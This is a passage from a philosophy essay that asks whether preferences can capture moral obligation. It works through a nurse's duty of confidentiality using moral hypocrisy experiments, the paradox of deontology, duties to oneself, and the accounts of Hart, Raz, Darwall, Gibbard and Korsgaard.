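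Perhaps some students had not decided before the toss what each side of the coin meant, and chose in their own favour afterwards. *Moral Hypocrisy* (1999), a follow-up from the same group, reports an experiment that ruled this out by labelling the coin, and the results were still unfair. In *Moral hypocrisy* (2002), Batson, Thompson and Chen considered whether students cheated because fairness was not on their minds, and whether the high moral ratings came from those who had honestly won the toss. They found support for neither.

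In *Moral masquerades*, Batson (2008) concluded that he and his colleagues had found little evidence that people want to be moral, but considerable evidence that they want to appear moral while avoiding the sacrifices morality requires. Another research group found that people in a dictator game would let a coin decide the payoffs only if they could fudge the result. *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* takes this as a sign that people who cheat on the toss are not deceiving themselves.

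Unlike the traffic-light task, these experiments recorded people's moral judgements separately from their choices, so they can show when people judge that they ought to do something but do not prefer to do it. A student who tosses the coin and ignores the result seems to accept that fairness is the right standard, since otherwise she would have little reason to toss it. But the ratings do not show whether she regards the toss as something she owes the other person or only as a nice gesture.

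Most people obeyed a pointless rule about a traffic light, but most of those who lost a coin toss seem to have ignored the result. One difference is that the experimenter told people to wait at the light, whereas the students could choose whether to use the coin. Another is that ignoring the coin is easier to excuse. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) argues that societies adopt categorical rules because people often have legitimate reasons for not cooperating, which makes it hard to tell why someone failed to cooperate. A student who ends up with the better task might have won the toss, but someone who drives through a red light has clearly broken a rule. Excuses cannot be the whole explanation, though, because labelling the coin did not make people fair.

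Making people self-aware did work. In another experiment in *Moral Hypocrisy*, people led to compare their behaviour with their standards assigned the tasks fairly, but only when they had the standards in mind before they acted. When they did not, self-awareness led them to adjust their standards to fit what they had done, and they behaved less morally. This makes it harder for a preferentist to treat people's stated views about norms as a record of what guides them. A student who says after the toss that her choice was fair may be reporting the standard she followed, or one she adopted because it excused her.

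## Is wanting a norm to hold the same as following it?

The students who tossed a coin for the better task and then ignored the result may have sincerely wanted fair procedures to be the rule, though they may also have cared nothing for fairness. A preference that a norm be in force is a preference about how a group lives, and one breach may not change that. Sometimes a breach even helps to keep the norm in force. The simplest version of the collapse objection starts from such cases: if someone can want a norm and still prefer to break it, wanting it is different from following it.

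### The free rider

Suppose the nurse wants hospitals to protect secrets because patients who distrust the staff hide facts that matter to their treatment. Living under the rule is worth 100 to her, and telling her brother is worth 6. If she can tell him without anyone finding out, the rule will stay in force, so she has four situations to rank.

| | She keeps the secret | She tells, unseen |
|---|---|---|
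| The rule is in force | 100 | 106 |
| There is no rule | 0 | 6 |

She would keep the secret if the rule's survival depended on it, since 100 is more than 6. But the rule will survive whether or not she tells, and she does better by 6 if she tells, with or without the rule. She would most like everyone else to keep the rule while she breaks it.

Unlike the colleague who hoped for an exemption, she wants the rule to cover her too. Perhaps she fears that an official exemption would become known and that others would demand one. She wants the set of permitted options, P(A), to be {keep} for every nurse, including herself. But her menu A is still {keep, tell}, and from it she prefers to tell. She has a preference over norms, and wants the rule to apply to her, but she isn't committed to it.

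A preferentist can answer that a committed nurse wants more than this. She wants people to obey the rule even when no one would see them break it. If each breach by anyone counts −8 for her, telling her brother brings her total down to 98, so she stays silent. The free rider and the committed nurse then differ in their preferences after all.

In *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, Scheffler (1985) gives a good reason to count breaches of a norm as bad whoever commits them. He argues that a moral theory that forbids certain acts even when they would benefit the person who does them needs a standpoint wider than her own interests, from which it is better that nobody break the rule. Otherwise it is hard to see what reason she has to keep the rule when it doesn't suit her. But if breaches are bad from that standpoint, fewer of them must be better, which creates a new problem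 for the preferentist.

### Breaking a rule to protect it

Suppose the hospital restricts access to patients' records whenever someone reports a leak. Five of the nurse's colleagues are each about to disclose a secret as serious as the fiancée's, and nothing she says will stop them. If she tells her brother, he will complain to the hospital, and the new restrictions will prevent all five disclosures. Suppose also that each breach counts as −1 and nothing else counts, including her own wish to tell. Staying silent scores −5 and telling her brother scores −1, so she should tell him, even though the only preference counted is her preference that people keep secrets.

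The philosopher Robert Nozick called this way of thinking a "utilitarianism of rights" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A utilitarian of rights tries to minimise total rights violations, much as an ordinary utilitarian tries to maximise total happiness. In an example from course notes on Nozick at Pomona College, a sheriff can save ten people from dying in a riot by executing one innocent person. If the rioters' killings would also violate rights, a utilitarian of rights would have the sheriff carry out the execution. Nozick instead treated rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing rights violations.

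Philip Pettit distinguishes between promoting a value and honouring it. People promote a value by acting so that there is more of it in the world, and honour it by acting in accordance with it themselves, even if there is less of it overall as a result. Pettit (2000), in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, used "instantiating" for what he had earlier called honouring, and illustrated the difference with two kinds of pacifist. One honours peace by refusing to use violence even if her refusal leads to more violence, and the other promotes it by being willing to fight a war to end all wars. The Quakers and Bertrand Russell both opposed the First World War, but Russell supported the Second and the Quakers did not.

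Pettit added that such circumstances are realistic, because what one person does affects the incentives and opportunities of others. Threatening violence may be the best way to make others give it up. A parent who campaigns for people to spend more time with their children may neglect her own. Courts that want offenders to get what they deserve might pass a few excessive sentences as a warning, so that fewer offenders escape punishment.

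The preferentist cannot avoid the difficulty by returning to the narrower preference that the norm be in force. If the hospital's rule is falling into disuse, a leak that causes a scandal may be the quickest way to revive it. Preferring a stricter norm that forbids breaches even to prevent other breaches doesn't help either, because a nurse could break that norm to get it adopted. Whatever state of the hospital she prefers, she could be in a situation where breaking the norm would bring that state about.

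### Counting breaches differently

A preferentist can repair the model by letting the nurse care more about her own breaches than about other people's. Her preference is then agent-relative, meaning that it gives a special place to the person who has it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* describes one way to distinguish agent-neutral theories, which give everyone the same aims, from agent-relative theories, which give at least some aims that differ from person to person. All nurses can share the aim "that nurses keep secrets", but "that I keep secrets" is a different aim for each of them.

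Let her score an outcome as follows:

V = −(a · n + b · l + c)

Here n is the number of breaches she commits now, l the number she commits later, and c the number other people commit. The weights a and b measure how much worse her own breaches are for her than a colleague's. In the original count, both weights were 1. If she raises both to 10, telling her brother scores −10 and silence scores −5, so she keeps the secret.

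Now suppose that her colleagues are discreet, but she knows that next month she will be lonely and will tell a friend the secrets of two other patients. If she tells her brother today, the hospital will bar her from the records and she will have nothing to tell the friend. Telling her brother scores −10 and silence scores −20, so she tells him. A larger weight on her own breaches would not change this, because it applies to both options and one breach always scores better than two. She would tell him even if avoiding her own breaches had absolute priority.

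Some people would accept breaking one small promise today to avoid breaking five like it next week, and this may be sensible. But Portmore (2021) explains in *Consequentializing Constraints* that Nozick's side constraints forbid a breach for the sake of any end, even committing fewer breaches oneself. Pettit made this distinction in a footnote, where he separated requiring a person to act on a pattern over her life as a whole from requiring her to act on it at every moment.

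The preferentist can represent the stricter requirement only by making the preference time-relative as well, so that a breach now counts for more than a later one. Suppose the nurse sets a at 100 and leaves b at 10. Telling her brother now scores −100 and the two later breaches together score −20, so she stays silent. The table compares the three versions.

| How she counts breaches | One breach now prevents five by colleagues | One breach now prevents two of her own later |
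|---|---|---|
| All count 1 | Tells (−1 against −5) | Tells (−1 against −2) |
| Her own count 10 | Silent (−10 against −5) | Tells (−10 against −20) |
| Her own count 100 now and 10 later | Silent (−100 against −5) | Silent (−100 against −20) |

With the weights in the bottom row, she would still break the rule and tell her brother if that prevented 101 breaches by colleagues or eleven of her own. Giving lexical priority to avoiding a breach now would rule this out, but it would bring back the problem with small risks.

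Time-relative preferences also have a drawback. Today the nurse gives any breach next month a weight of 10, but when she is about to commit it, she will give it a weight of 100. She would therefore do less today to prevent the breach than she will later wish she had. Strotz described such changes in preference, and the preferentist had favoured Gul and Pesendorfer's account of Ulysses to avoid them.

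### "That I not break it now"

In ordinary cases, the repaired model reproduces the behaviour of someone who honours the rule. The nurse doesn't break it for her own benefit, nor does she break it to restrain her colleagues or herself. But she stays silent because of a first-order preference that she herself not break the rule now, and no longer because of a preference over norms.

Wanting a rule to be in force and preferring to follow it are different preferences, and a person can have either without the other. The free rider wants the rule in force but prefers to break it. A nurse may vote against the rule because she thinks hospitals are too secretive, yet refuse to break it because she agreed to the terms of her job. She has the preference that keeps people from breaking rules, but she would be pleased if the hospital repealed this one.

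A preferentist can still say that a full account of the nurse's preferences includes a preference not to break the rule now. That protects the general claim that preferences can represent rule-following, but premise 4 is more specific, and its list did not include this preference. The free rider shows that a person can want the rule, and want to be subject to it, without following it. The preferentist therefore has to add an agent-relative and time-relative first-order preference to the list, and this addition explains most of the nurse's conduct.

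The addition also changes what nurses have in common. Pettit argued that anyone who thinks honouring a value is right must accept a relativity of this kind. Calling an act right, he reasoned, commits a person to there being a reason to prefer that it happen. If it is right for nurse A to keep a secret, it is right for any nurse in the same circumstances. A then has reason to prefer that every nurse keep secrets, and so to break one confidence when that would protect many. She can escape only if "right" behaves like "prudent", which refers to A's interests when A is deciding and to B's interests when B is. Pettit wrote the two readings as follows:

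1. For every X, it is right_A that X keep the secret.
2. For every X, it is right_X that X keep the secret.

On the upper reading, A has reason to promote secrecy among nurses generally. On the lower reading, A has reason to keep her own secrets and B has reason to keep hers, but A may have no reason to want B to keep hers. Pettit compared people in this position to patriots of different countries, who understand one another's devotion without caring about the same country. He considered this a serious drawback for theories of honouring, though not necessarily a decisive one. The difficulty for the preferentist is that if each nurse in a hospital wants only her own hands clean, they could all follow the rule without sharing a wish that it hold.

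### Where the weights come from

The weights of 10 and 100 gave the right answers because they were chosen to do so. Nozick foresaw this move in a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He observed that one could turn a side constraint into a goal by giving infinite negative weight to "my" violating someone's rights, and he called such devices "gimmicky". The question of whether the weights have any independent support is closely related to what moral philosophers call the paradox of deontology. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results.

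Scheffler stated the paradox as a conflict with what he called maximising rationality. If you accept that a goal is desirable, and one of two options is certain to achieve it better, then other things being equal it is rational to choose that option. A deontologist objects to breaches but forbids the act that would lead to the fewest. She might answer that each person's goal is only to avoid their own breaches. Scheffler replied that this personal goal appears to derive from the general objection to breaches. If the nurse's breach is bad because patients are entitled to their secrets, her colleagues' breaches are bad for the same reason, and that reason does not make hers ten times worse.

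Scheffler pointed out that an egoist faces no such paradox, because she never claims that it matters from any wider standpoint whether other people get what they want. The nurse could likewise say that she cares only about her own record. Her preference would then be coherent, but she would seem to care more about her record than about her patients.

Philippa Foot had tried to dissolve the paradox by denying that we can meaningfully call the outcome of an unjust act "a better state of affairs". In her view, such comparisons belong to benevolence, which applies only within the limits of justice. Scheffler thought the comparison makes sense. He also thought the puzzle survives without it, since we need only say that fewer breaches will occur if the nurse tells. He allowed that restrictions of this kind might still be defensible if someone found a further rationale for them or showed that maximising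 is only one part of rationality, but he had not found a convincing case for either.

Kieran Setiya's "Must Consequentialists Kill?" (2018) offers a way to avoid agent-relative preferences. Setiya denies that only the person acting should object to killing one to save others. He says that when you should not harm one person to benefit others, "you should not want others to do so either" (quoted in Richard Chappell's 2017 blog post *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology*). Dougherty (2013) had similarly proposed that everyone shares the aim that nobody kill to prevent more killings by others.

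In the hospital case, this means counting an ordinary breach as −1 and a breach committed to prevent other breaches as, say, −10, whoever commits it. The nurse's telling scores −10 and her silence −5. If the same penalty applies when the breaches she prevents are her own, telling is again worse, because it scores −10 and her two later breaches score −2. The preference doesn't refer to "I" or "now", and all the nurses can share it. It would suit the preferentist well because it is about how everyone in the hospital behaves, which makes it much closer to a preference over norms.

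Chappell argues in *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it* that no such ranking can be acceptable. He asks how a bystander should rank four outcomes: five murders, one wrongful killing that prevents them, the same killing when it fails to prevent them, and six murders. To illustrate his argument with numbers, let five murders score −5 and six score −6.

1. The killing that fails leaves six people dead, and is no worse than six ordinary murders. It scores at least −6.
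2. Once the one person is dead, it matters a great deal whether the other five live. The successful killing must therefore be better than the failed one by more than the value of preventing a single murder, so it scores more than −5.
3. But then the bystander should prefer the successful killing to the five murders, which score exactly −5. Setiya's view requires the opposite preference.

The penalty of −10 avoids the contradiction only by violating step 1. If the nurse tells her brother and the hospital fails to act, the total is −15, whereas six nurses gossiping for fun would score −6. The model implies that disclosing a secret to protect other patients is far worse than disclosing one for amusement. A defender of Setiya could accept this and argue that using one person to help others is a special kind of wrong, but that is a surprising belief for someone who cares about patients.

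Chappell concludes that deontology is either false or "quiet", meaning that its constraints guide the person acting but give nobody else a reason to want her to obey them. He finds quiet deontology unattractive because, on that view, an ideal observer would hope that people do wrong. Most deontologists seem untroubled by this. In *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote*, he reports that all but two of those who commented on his paper came to endorse the quiet view, and that one journal rejected the paper because the point seemed obvious. If they are right, a nurse may consistently refuse to break the rule herself while hoping that other nurses break it whenever that prevents more breaches.

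Other critics, Cox and Hammerton (2021), argue in *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints* that Setiya's proposal fails to capture some features of the constraints it is meant to explain. The proposal also fits the nurse's case less well than it fits killing. Setiya accepts that, other things being equal, each of us should prefer someone else breaking a promise to breaking one ourselves. A nurse's duty to her own patient is more like a promise than like the general prohibition on killing, so even on his view her preference may have to refer to herself.

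Defenders of agent-relative preferences deny that these preferences are a trick. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* bases a theory on the attitudes a person has to herself as "I", and holds that the theory's resemblance to constraints is no coincidence, because other moral theories produce constraints through the same feature. Christopher Howard objects that agent-relative theories can capture constraints only by getting other moral facts wrong. Hammerton replies that Howard's intuitions rest on a misunderstanding of how such theories work. Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, argues that judging acts by their outcomes was appealing because of a picture on which killing and letting die are alike, and that anyone who calls killing the worse outcome has abandoned that picture.

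A preferentist who only wants to describe people need not show that the nurse ought to give her own breaches extra weight, as long as people do. The traffic-light experiments suggest that many people care about their own compliance for its own sake. But no participant could prevent other people's breaches by crossing early, so the results cannot show whether people give their own breaches extra weight, or how much.

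Even an accurate set of weights would not explain why the nurse has them. Portmore, who defends an agent-relative theory, holds that what we should do depends on what ends we should have. Someone who believes in side constraints would reverse the explanation and say that we should aim never to break a promise because we must not break promises. Most nurses would probably explain their silence in the second way. If the nurse would rather not tell her brother because she thinks she has no right to, her preference is real and a model can record it, but she has it because she already believes she is bound.

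## Can a person be bound by a rule because they prefer to be?

The nurse says she prefers to keep silent because she is bound to. A preferentist might reply that she is bound because she wants to live under a rule of confidentiality. A full account of her preferences would then include the source of her obligation.

Obligations outlast the wish to comply with them. Bernard Williams, who thought philosophers made too much of obligation, wrote in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that once someone has a moral obligation, preferring not to be bound does not excuse them. But if the nurse's obligation rests on her preference for being bound, it should disappear when the preference does.

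### Whoever can bind can release

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that a sovereign is not subject to his own laws, because he can repeal any law that troubles him, and someone who can be free whenever he likes is free already. Hobbes concluded that whoever can bind can also release, so "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* notes that Hobbes was discussing legal obligations, but philosophers have applied the same reasoning to moral ones.

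If the nurse's duty came only from her preference for having it, her position would be like the sovereign's. Her duty would be even weaker than his in one respect, because he has to act to repeal a law, whereas her preference could fade without her deciding to give it up.

Marcus Singer turned Hobbes's remark into an argument in "On Duties to Oneself" (1959). It has three premises:

1. If A has a duty to B, then B has a right against A.
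2. If B has a right against A, B can give it up and release A from the duty.
3. No one can release herself from an obligation.

When A and B are the same person, the first two premises imply that she can release herself, which contradicts the third. Singer concluded that nobody has duties to herself, and that a person who "promises herself" to spend less time on her phone is only expressing her determination to do so.

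The most popular response to Singer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to reject the first or second premise, so that people can have duties to themselves that they cannot waive. More recently, some philosophers have rejected the third premise instead. Their argument resembles G. A. Cohen's reply to Hobbes that a law binds the sovereign until he repeals it, even if he could repeal it at any moment. Similarly, if you promise a friend a lift, she can release you whenever she likes, but you owe her the lift until she does. Rosati holds in *The Importance of Self-Promises* that someone who makes a promise to herself is also bound until she releases herself.

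Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, tests Hobbes's reasoning in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. If ◊p means that p is permissible, Hobbes needs this principle:

◊◊p → ◊p

Muñoz gives a counterexample to the principle that anything you may make permissible is already permissible. You may ask your neighbour Carol if you can ride her bicycle, and if she agrees, you may ride it. It doesn't follow that you may ride it without asking.

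Cohen's answer is good, but it explains how promises can bind us better than it explains how preferences can. A sovereign who no longer wants a law has not thereby repealed it, so it can still bind him, whereas a person is free of a preference as soon as they lose it.

Even very weak obligations have this separation. Molina (2023), in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, argues that we can owe other people things while keeping the power to release ourselves. Molina calls these obligations "commitments", which is not Sen's use of the word. In one example, Paula has agreed with her partner John to be sexually faithful. Her obligation is about as weak as an obligation can be, because she can end the arrangement whenever she chooses by telling him so. But until she tells him, she owes him fidelity, even if she has privately changed her mind.

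### How hard is it to release oneself?

Muñoz himself doubts that duties we can waive at will give us reasons to comply. Suppose you promised to drive someone home from the airport, and you know she will gladly let you off if you ask. You owe her the lift, but in Muñoz's view the promise gives you no reason to drive to the airport, since you could just as well phone her and be released. It only gives you a reason not to leave her stranded without asking. He explains this with a principle he calls Stability: a reason for doing something can't depend for its force on your doing it. He thinks waivable duties to oneself fail this test because, by deciding to harm herself, a person consents to the harm.

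Muñoz still counts them as duties, but Paul Schofield disagrees. In a 2021 article he compared a person with such a duty to a prisoner holding the keys to her own handcuffs. Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, agrees with Schofield that a duty must give people a reason to comply. We blame people for violating their duties without an excuse, and it would be odd to blame someone while granting that she had sufficient reason for what she did. Schaab's example is Francis, a painter who destroys his masterpiece because his brother mocks it. Francis later blames himself, which would make little sense if destroying the painting had also released him from any duty to respect his own work.

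Schaab's solution is that releasing oneself from a duty takes more than simply choosing to. In one version, the philosopher Yuliya Kanygina argues that a person releases herself only if she endorses the release on reflection. On her view, a medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado has not released himself from his duty not to harm himself, but a leading scientist who takes the same drug after deciding that the research is worth the risk has.

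The preferentist can borrow this condition. If the nurse's duty depends on her considered preferences, she still has it after the bad month that left her indifferent to confidentiality, because a change of mind caused by exhaustion counts no more than one caused by bravado.

But suppose another nurse thinks about confidentiality for a year, reads the arguments on both sides, and calmly decides that hospitals make too much of it. She meets Kanygina's condition. If nothing but her own preferences binds her, she may now tell her brother about his fiancée. Telling him would be wrong only if she still preferred, on reflection, to be under the rule. Confidentiality would then require only that a nurse stick to what she prefers on reflection, and she could free herself from it by changing her mind thoroughly enough.

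### Preferring to be bound whatever one later prefers

The preferentist's best answer is to build permanence into what the nurse prefers. Today she can prefer that the rule apply to her next year, whatever she wants by then. Let B stand for "the rule binds me next year" and W for "next year I want it to". Her preference is:

(B and not W) ≻ (not B and not W)

A person can prefer to be bound by a rule even if she later comes to dislike it. This preference is coherent, and it is similar to Ulysses' attitude to the rope that tied him to the mast. It also shows that the contrast between obligations and preferences is less simple than it looks. A preference may not last, but it can be about a time when the person no longer has it. For example, someone who makes a will wants her instructions followed after her death, when she will no longer want anything.

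The ranking doesn't determine whether B is true. The nurse may have the opposite preference by next year, and the preferentist has to explain why the earlier one should prevail. Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit land and to lose his ideals as he ages. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. The document and the promise constrain the older man. If the younger man had merely wanted his older self to give the land away, the older man could have kept it without breaking any agreement.

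According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schofield thinks we owe it to our future selves not to hamstring their choices. On that view, the young socialist may have wronged the older man by binding him. Whether or not Schofield is right, we need a principle about how people may treat their earlier and later selves before we can tell which preference has authority, and the fact that the nurse once had a very firm preference doesn't give us one.

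Preferring to be bound by a rule is not enough to make a person bound by it, and the same is true of other statuses. A man may want to be married to his neighbour, and want the marriage to last whatever he later feels, but that does not make him married. The legal philosopher Donald Regan made a related point about promises. He argued that we cannot infer that promises are binding from the claim that it would be a good thing if they were.

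Joseph Raz offered a way to explain how people can bind themselves. He thought that they have normative powers, which let them change their obligations by acting in certain ways. As Molina quotes him, an act exercises such a power if it changes someone's obligations because it is desirable, all things considered, that they be able to change them by that act. A nurse signing a contract with a hospital is a plausible example. But then her signature binds her, and her preference only helps to explain why she signed. A nurse who signs reluctantly because she needs the salary has the same duty as a colleague who signs enthusiastically. Someone who admires the profession and wishes he were under its rules, but never trained or signed anything, does not have that duty.

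So a preference for being bound no matter what is only a wish to have an obligation. To show that someone with this wish has the obligation, the preferentist needs a reason to think that people have the power to create obligations.

The preferentist could look to a group for the power to bind a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself* recount that Jean-Jacques Rousseau accepted the maxim that nobody is bound by commitments to himself, but held that citizens can have duties to the sovereign people because each citizen is only part of it. Hobbes's argument doesn't free a citizen who cannot repeal the law alone. Similarly, if nurses as a group want confidentiality, one nurse cannot end the rule by changing her mind. Her obligation would then depend on other people's preferences as well as her own, and the preferentist would have to show that the group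 can do more than pressure her.

### Hart on the gunman

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished pressure from obligation in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A gunman threatens to shoot a bank clerk unless he hands over the money. If the clerk obeys, we can say that he was *obliged* to hand it over, but not that he *had an obligation* to.

Whether someone was obliged to act usually depends on his beliefs and motives. The clerk was obliged because he thought he would be shot and preferred losing the bank's money to losing his life. Having an obligation doesn't depend on such facts. In Hart's example, a man has a duty to report for military service even if he is sure that nobody will catch him and he has nothing to fear.

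A preference model explains the clerk's behaviour perfectly. The worry is that it explains the nurse's behaviour in the same way, with her dislike of breaking the rule simply taking the place of the gun.

Hart's account of rules shows what such a model might lack. If most people in a group go to the cinema on Saturdays but nobody criticises those who stay at home, the group has only a habit. In a group with a rule, members treat a pattern of behaviour as a standard for everyone. They criticise people who depart from it, demand that they conform, and regard both as justified. Hart called this attitude the internal point of view. An observer who ignored it might predict that cars will stop at a red light, just as he predicts rain from dark clouds, but he would not understand that drivers treat the light as a signal *to* stop.

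The preferentist can reply that the internal point of view is an attitude, so she can describe it in terms of preferences. Members of the group prefer that everyone conform, themselves included, and that people who don't conform face criticism. They also prefer to accept criticism when they deserve it. She can therefore distinguish a rule from a habit if her model covers the whole hospital. This also solves part of the problem of permanence. If the nurse stops caring about confidentiality but everyone around her still demands it, the rule still applies to her in the model.

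This description depends on the word "deserve". Members of a protection racket may prefer that shopkeepers pay and that those who refuse suffer for it, while nobody involved thinks the suffering is justified. Without the idea of justified criticism, the preferentist's description fits both the racket and the rule. If she includes that idea, she relies on a normative judgement and not only on a ranking.

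Hart also thought that people can accept a rule without favouring it. They may accept it out of self-interest or tradition, or because they want to do what others do. A skipper can vote against the catch limit, then report crews that exceed it and admit fault when she exceeds it herself.

Even a complete description of everybody's attitudes would establish only that the group has the rule. The villagers who keep one caste away from the well may sincerely regard their demands as justified, but this gives the people they exclude no moral duty to stay away. Hart was describing how social rules work and did not claim that every accepted rule is morally binding. Group preferences might therefore explain obligations in his social sense, but the nurse thinks she owes her patient silence and would think so even if all her colleagues gossiped.

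### Raz on reasons that exclude other reasons

Raz thought obligations affect a person's reasoning in a special way. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he illustrated this with Ann, who is looking for an investment. Late one evening, a friend offers her one that she must accept or refuse by midnight. She has all the documents, but the proposal is complicated, and she has had a long and upsetting day. Ann turns it down without trying to work out whether it is a good investment, because she doesn't trust her judgement that evening.

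Her tiredness doesn't affect how good the investment is, but it gives her a reason not to act on her own assessment. Raz called this an exclusionary reason, meaning a reason not to act for certain other reasons. An ordinary reason against the investment, such as high fees, would have to outweigh the reasons in its favour, whereas an exclusionary reason removes those reasons from the decision, however strong they are.

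Raz held that promises and rules work partly by excluding some reasons from consideration. In his example, Colin has promised his wife that he will make decisions about their son's education only in the son's interests. He is considering an expensive school, but paying for it would prevent him from quitting his job to write a book. Suppose the school's benefit to his son counts as +3 and the lost book as −5. If Colin weighed both, the total would be −2 and he would refuse the school. But his promise excludes the book, so the total is +3 and he chooses the school.

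A preferentist can reproduce that choice with a lexical ordering in which Colin compares schools by his son's interests and considers the book only to break ties. Or she can use a filter that deletes the book before adding up the considerations:

V(a) = Σ rᵢ(a), summed only over the reasons i that the promise admits

Here rᵢ(a) is the weight of reason i for or against option a. The two constructions differ when two schools are equally good for the boy. The book then breaks the tie under the lexical ordering, but not under the filter. The filter is closer to Colin's promise to disregard everything except his son's interests.

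But Colin's promise also concerned his motives. If he chooses the school to impress his neighbours, he makes the choice that the filter yields but still breaks his promise. The preferentist can answer that Colin has a second-order preference not to be moved by his wish for status or his wish to write. The original reply most resembles a theory of obligation here, because second-order preferences and exclusionary reasons both concern what moves a person to act.

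Preferring to ignore a consideration is still different from having a good reason to ignore it. Suppose Ann is wide awake and refuses to look at the documents because she prefers not to think about money. She has the second-order preference and makes the same choice, but her friend could fairly tell her that she is being lazy. Now suppose she is exhausted and overconfident, and would love to spend the evening on the documents. She has no preference for ignoring her own assessment, but she still has a good reason to ignore it. Similarly, if Colin changes his mind and wants the book to count, his promise still excludes it until his wife releases him. A filter can represent which considerations a person leaves out, but not whether she is right to do so.

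### What the patient can demand

Colin's wife can release him because he made the promise to her. The nurse also owes her duty to someone, her brother's fiancée. Hart pictured such an obligation as a chain that binds one person while another person holds the other end.

Stephen Darwall developed this idea in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). Suppose someone is standing on your foot. You might get him to move by making him sympathise with you. He would then see your pain as a bad thing, which gives a reason to anyone able to stop it. Or you might demand that he get off your foot. The demand gives him a reason that is addressed to him in particular and depends on your authority to make demands of him and hold him accountable. Darwall calls such reasons second-personal.

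Molina lists three signs that one person owes something to another, and the patient's relation to the nurse has all of them. The patient can appropriately demand silence and blame the nurse for breaking it, and only the patient has the right to forgive her. All three signs remain even if the nurse rejects the whole idea of confidentiality, so she can't answer the patient's complaint by saying she never wanted the rule.

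The preferentist's best reply is to count the patient's preferences too. The patient wants the nurse to keep quiet, and most people want patients to control who learns their secrets. A model that includes these preferences seems to include the patient's claim on the nurse.

However, the patient's claim also differs from what she wants. Suppose she wouldn't mind if her fiancé knew about her treatment, but has never told anyone this. If the nurse guesses correctly and tells him, the nurse still breaks the patient's confidence. Schaab quotes a similar example from Schofield, in which you may not enter someone's house just because you know they would have agreed if you had asked. Now suppose instead that the patient hopes her fiancé won't find out, but signs a form allowing the staff to tell him because her doctor advised it. The nurse may then tell him. In both cases, the nurse's duty depends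 on what the patient has authorised, not on what she privately prefers.

Patients also want many things they cannot demand. The patient may want the nurse to be more cheerful, or to lend her money, and may want these things more than secrecy.

A preferentist could say that people prefer a general rule under which a patient's permission counts and her private wishes do not. That may explain why hospitals adopt such rules. But Regan's point applies here too, because a widespread preference that patients have authority over their secrets doesn't by itself give them that authority.

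Darwall's theory doesn't force the preferentist to accept that patients have authority. He explains authority, accountability and second-personal reasons in terms of one another, so a preferentist who doubts that any of them exist could reject all three. She could insist that people want things, make demands and resent those who ignore them, and that there is nothing further to explain. Most people would find this hard to believe about a patient whose nurse has betrayed her, but there is a more careful version of the view.

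### Gibbard: accepting a norm is all there is to explain

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard argued that moral judgements express the acceptance of norms. Roughly, to call an act wrong is to accept norms under which it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to be angry with her. On this view, someone who judges that the nurse must keep quiet is expressing his own acceptance of a norm that forbids her to tell, not describing her preferences or anyone else's.

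Gibbard represented the content of normative judgements with pairs ⟨w, n⟩, where w is a complete description of how things might be and n is a complete system of norms. "The nurse must not tell" is true at a pair if n forbids telling in w. Let w₁ be a situation in which she cares about confidentiality and w₂ one in which she has stopped caring. If n forbids nurses to tell, regardless of what they want, it forbids telling in both situations. Anyone who accepts n, including the nurse today, will therefore judge that she would still be bound if she stopped caring.

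This explains permanence better than a preference for being bound whatever happens, which left open whether the nurse would be bound next year. For Gibbard, asking whether she would be bound is asking which norms to accept for that situation, and there is no separate fact that accepting them has to create.

Appealing to norms helps the preferentist but also creates a problem, because accepting a norm is not the same as having a preference. Gibbard illustrated the difference with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter ordered people to give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. Many protested but continued. Gibbard suggested that they accepted a norm against causing such harm but were "in the grip" of other norms about cooperating with people in authority. A model fitted to their choices would represent them as preferring to obey, but free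 discussion would reveal the norm they accepted.

The preferentist can reply that by "preferences" she means overall judgements, which are closer to acceptance than choices are. But a ranking only compares options, whereas norms classify acts as required, permitted or forbidden, and determine which feelings make sense. For example, a nurse in a moral dilemma might accept norms under which guilt makes sense whatever she does, and her ranking of the options cannot show this. To use Gibbard's theory, the preferentist would have to change premise 4 so that commitment consists in accepting norms, or broaden the word "preference" to cover acceptance. Gibbard's later book *Thinking How to Live* (2003) reduces the broadening needed, because it replaces norms with plans for what to do in every possible situation, including that of a nurse who no longer cares.

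The theory also leaves the obligation out of the model of the nurse once she stops accepting the norm. The judgement that she is bound then corresponds only to other people's acceptance of the norm, not to any attitude of her own.

### Korsgaard: endorsement is the source of obligation

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard locates the source of obligation within the person. She starts from the fact that people can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. A desire gives them a reason to act only if, on reflection, they can endorse acting on it. What they can endorse depends on their practical identities, the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as nurse, parent or citizen. An obligation rules out acts that would betray such an identity. A woman who values herself as a nurse cannot tell her patient's secret without, in a sense, ceasing to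 be who she takes herself to be.

Korsgaard's account is much closer to the original reply than Gibbard's theory, because reflective endorsement resembles a second-order preference about which desires to act on. Frankfurt's theory of the will gives endorsement a similar role. Korsgaard's account also faces Hobbes's problem. Cohen's remarks about the sovereign come from his commentary on her book, where he asked why I can't change the laws that bind me if I make them.

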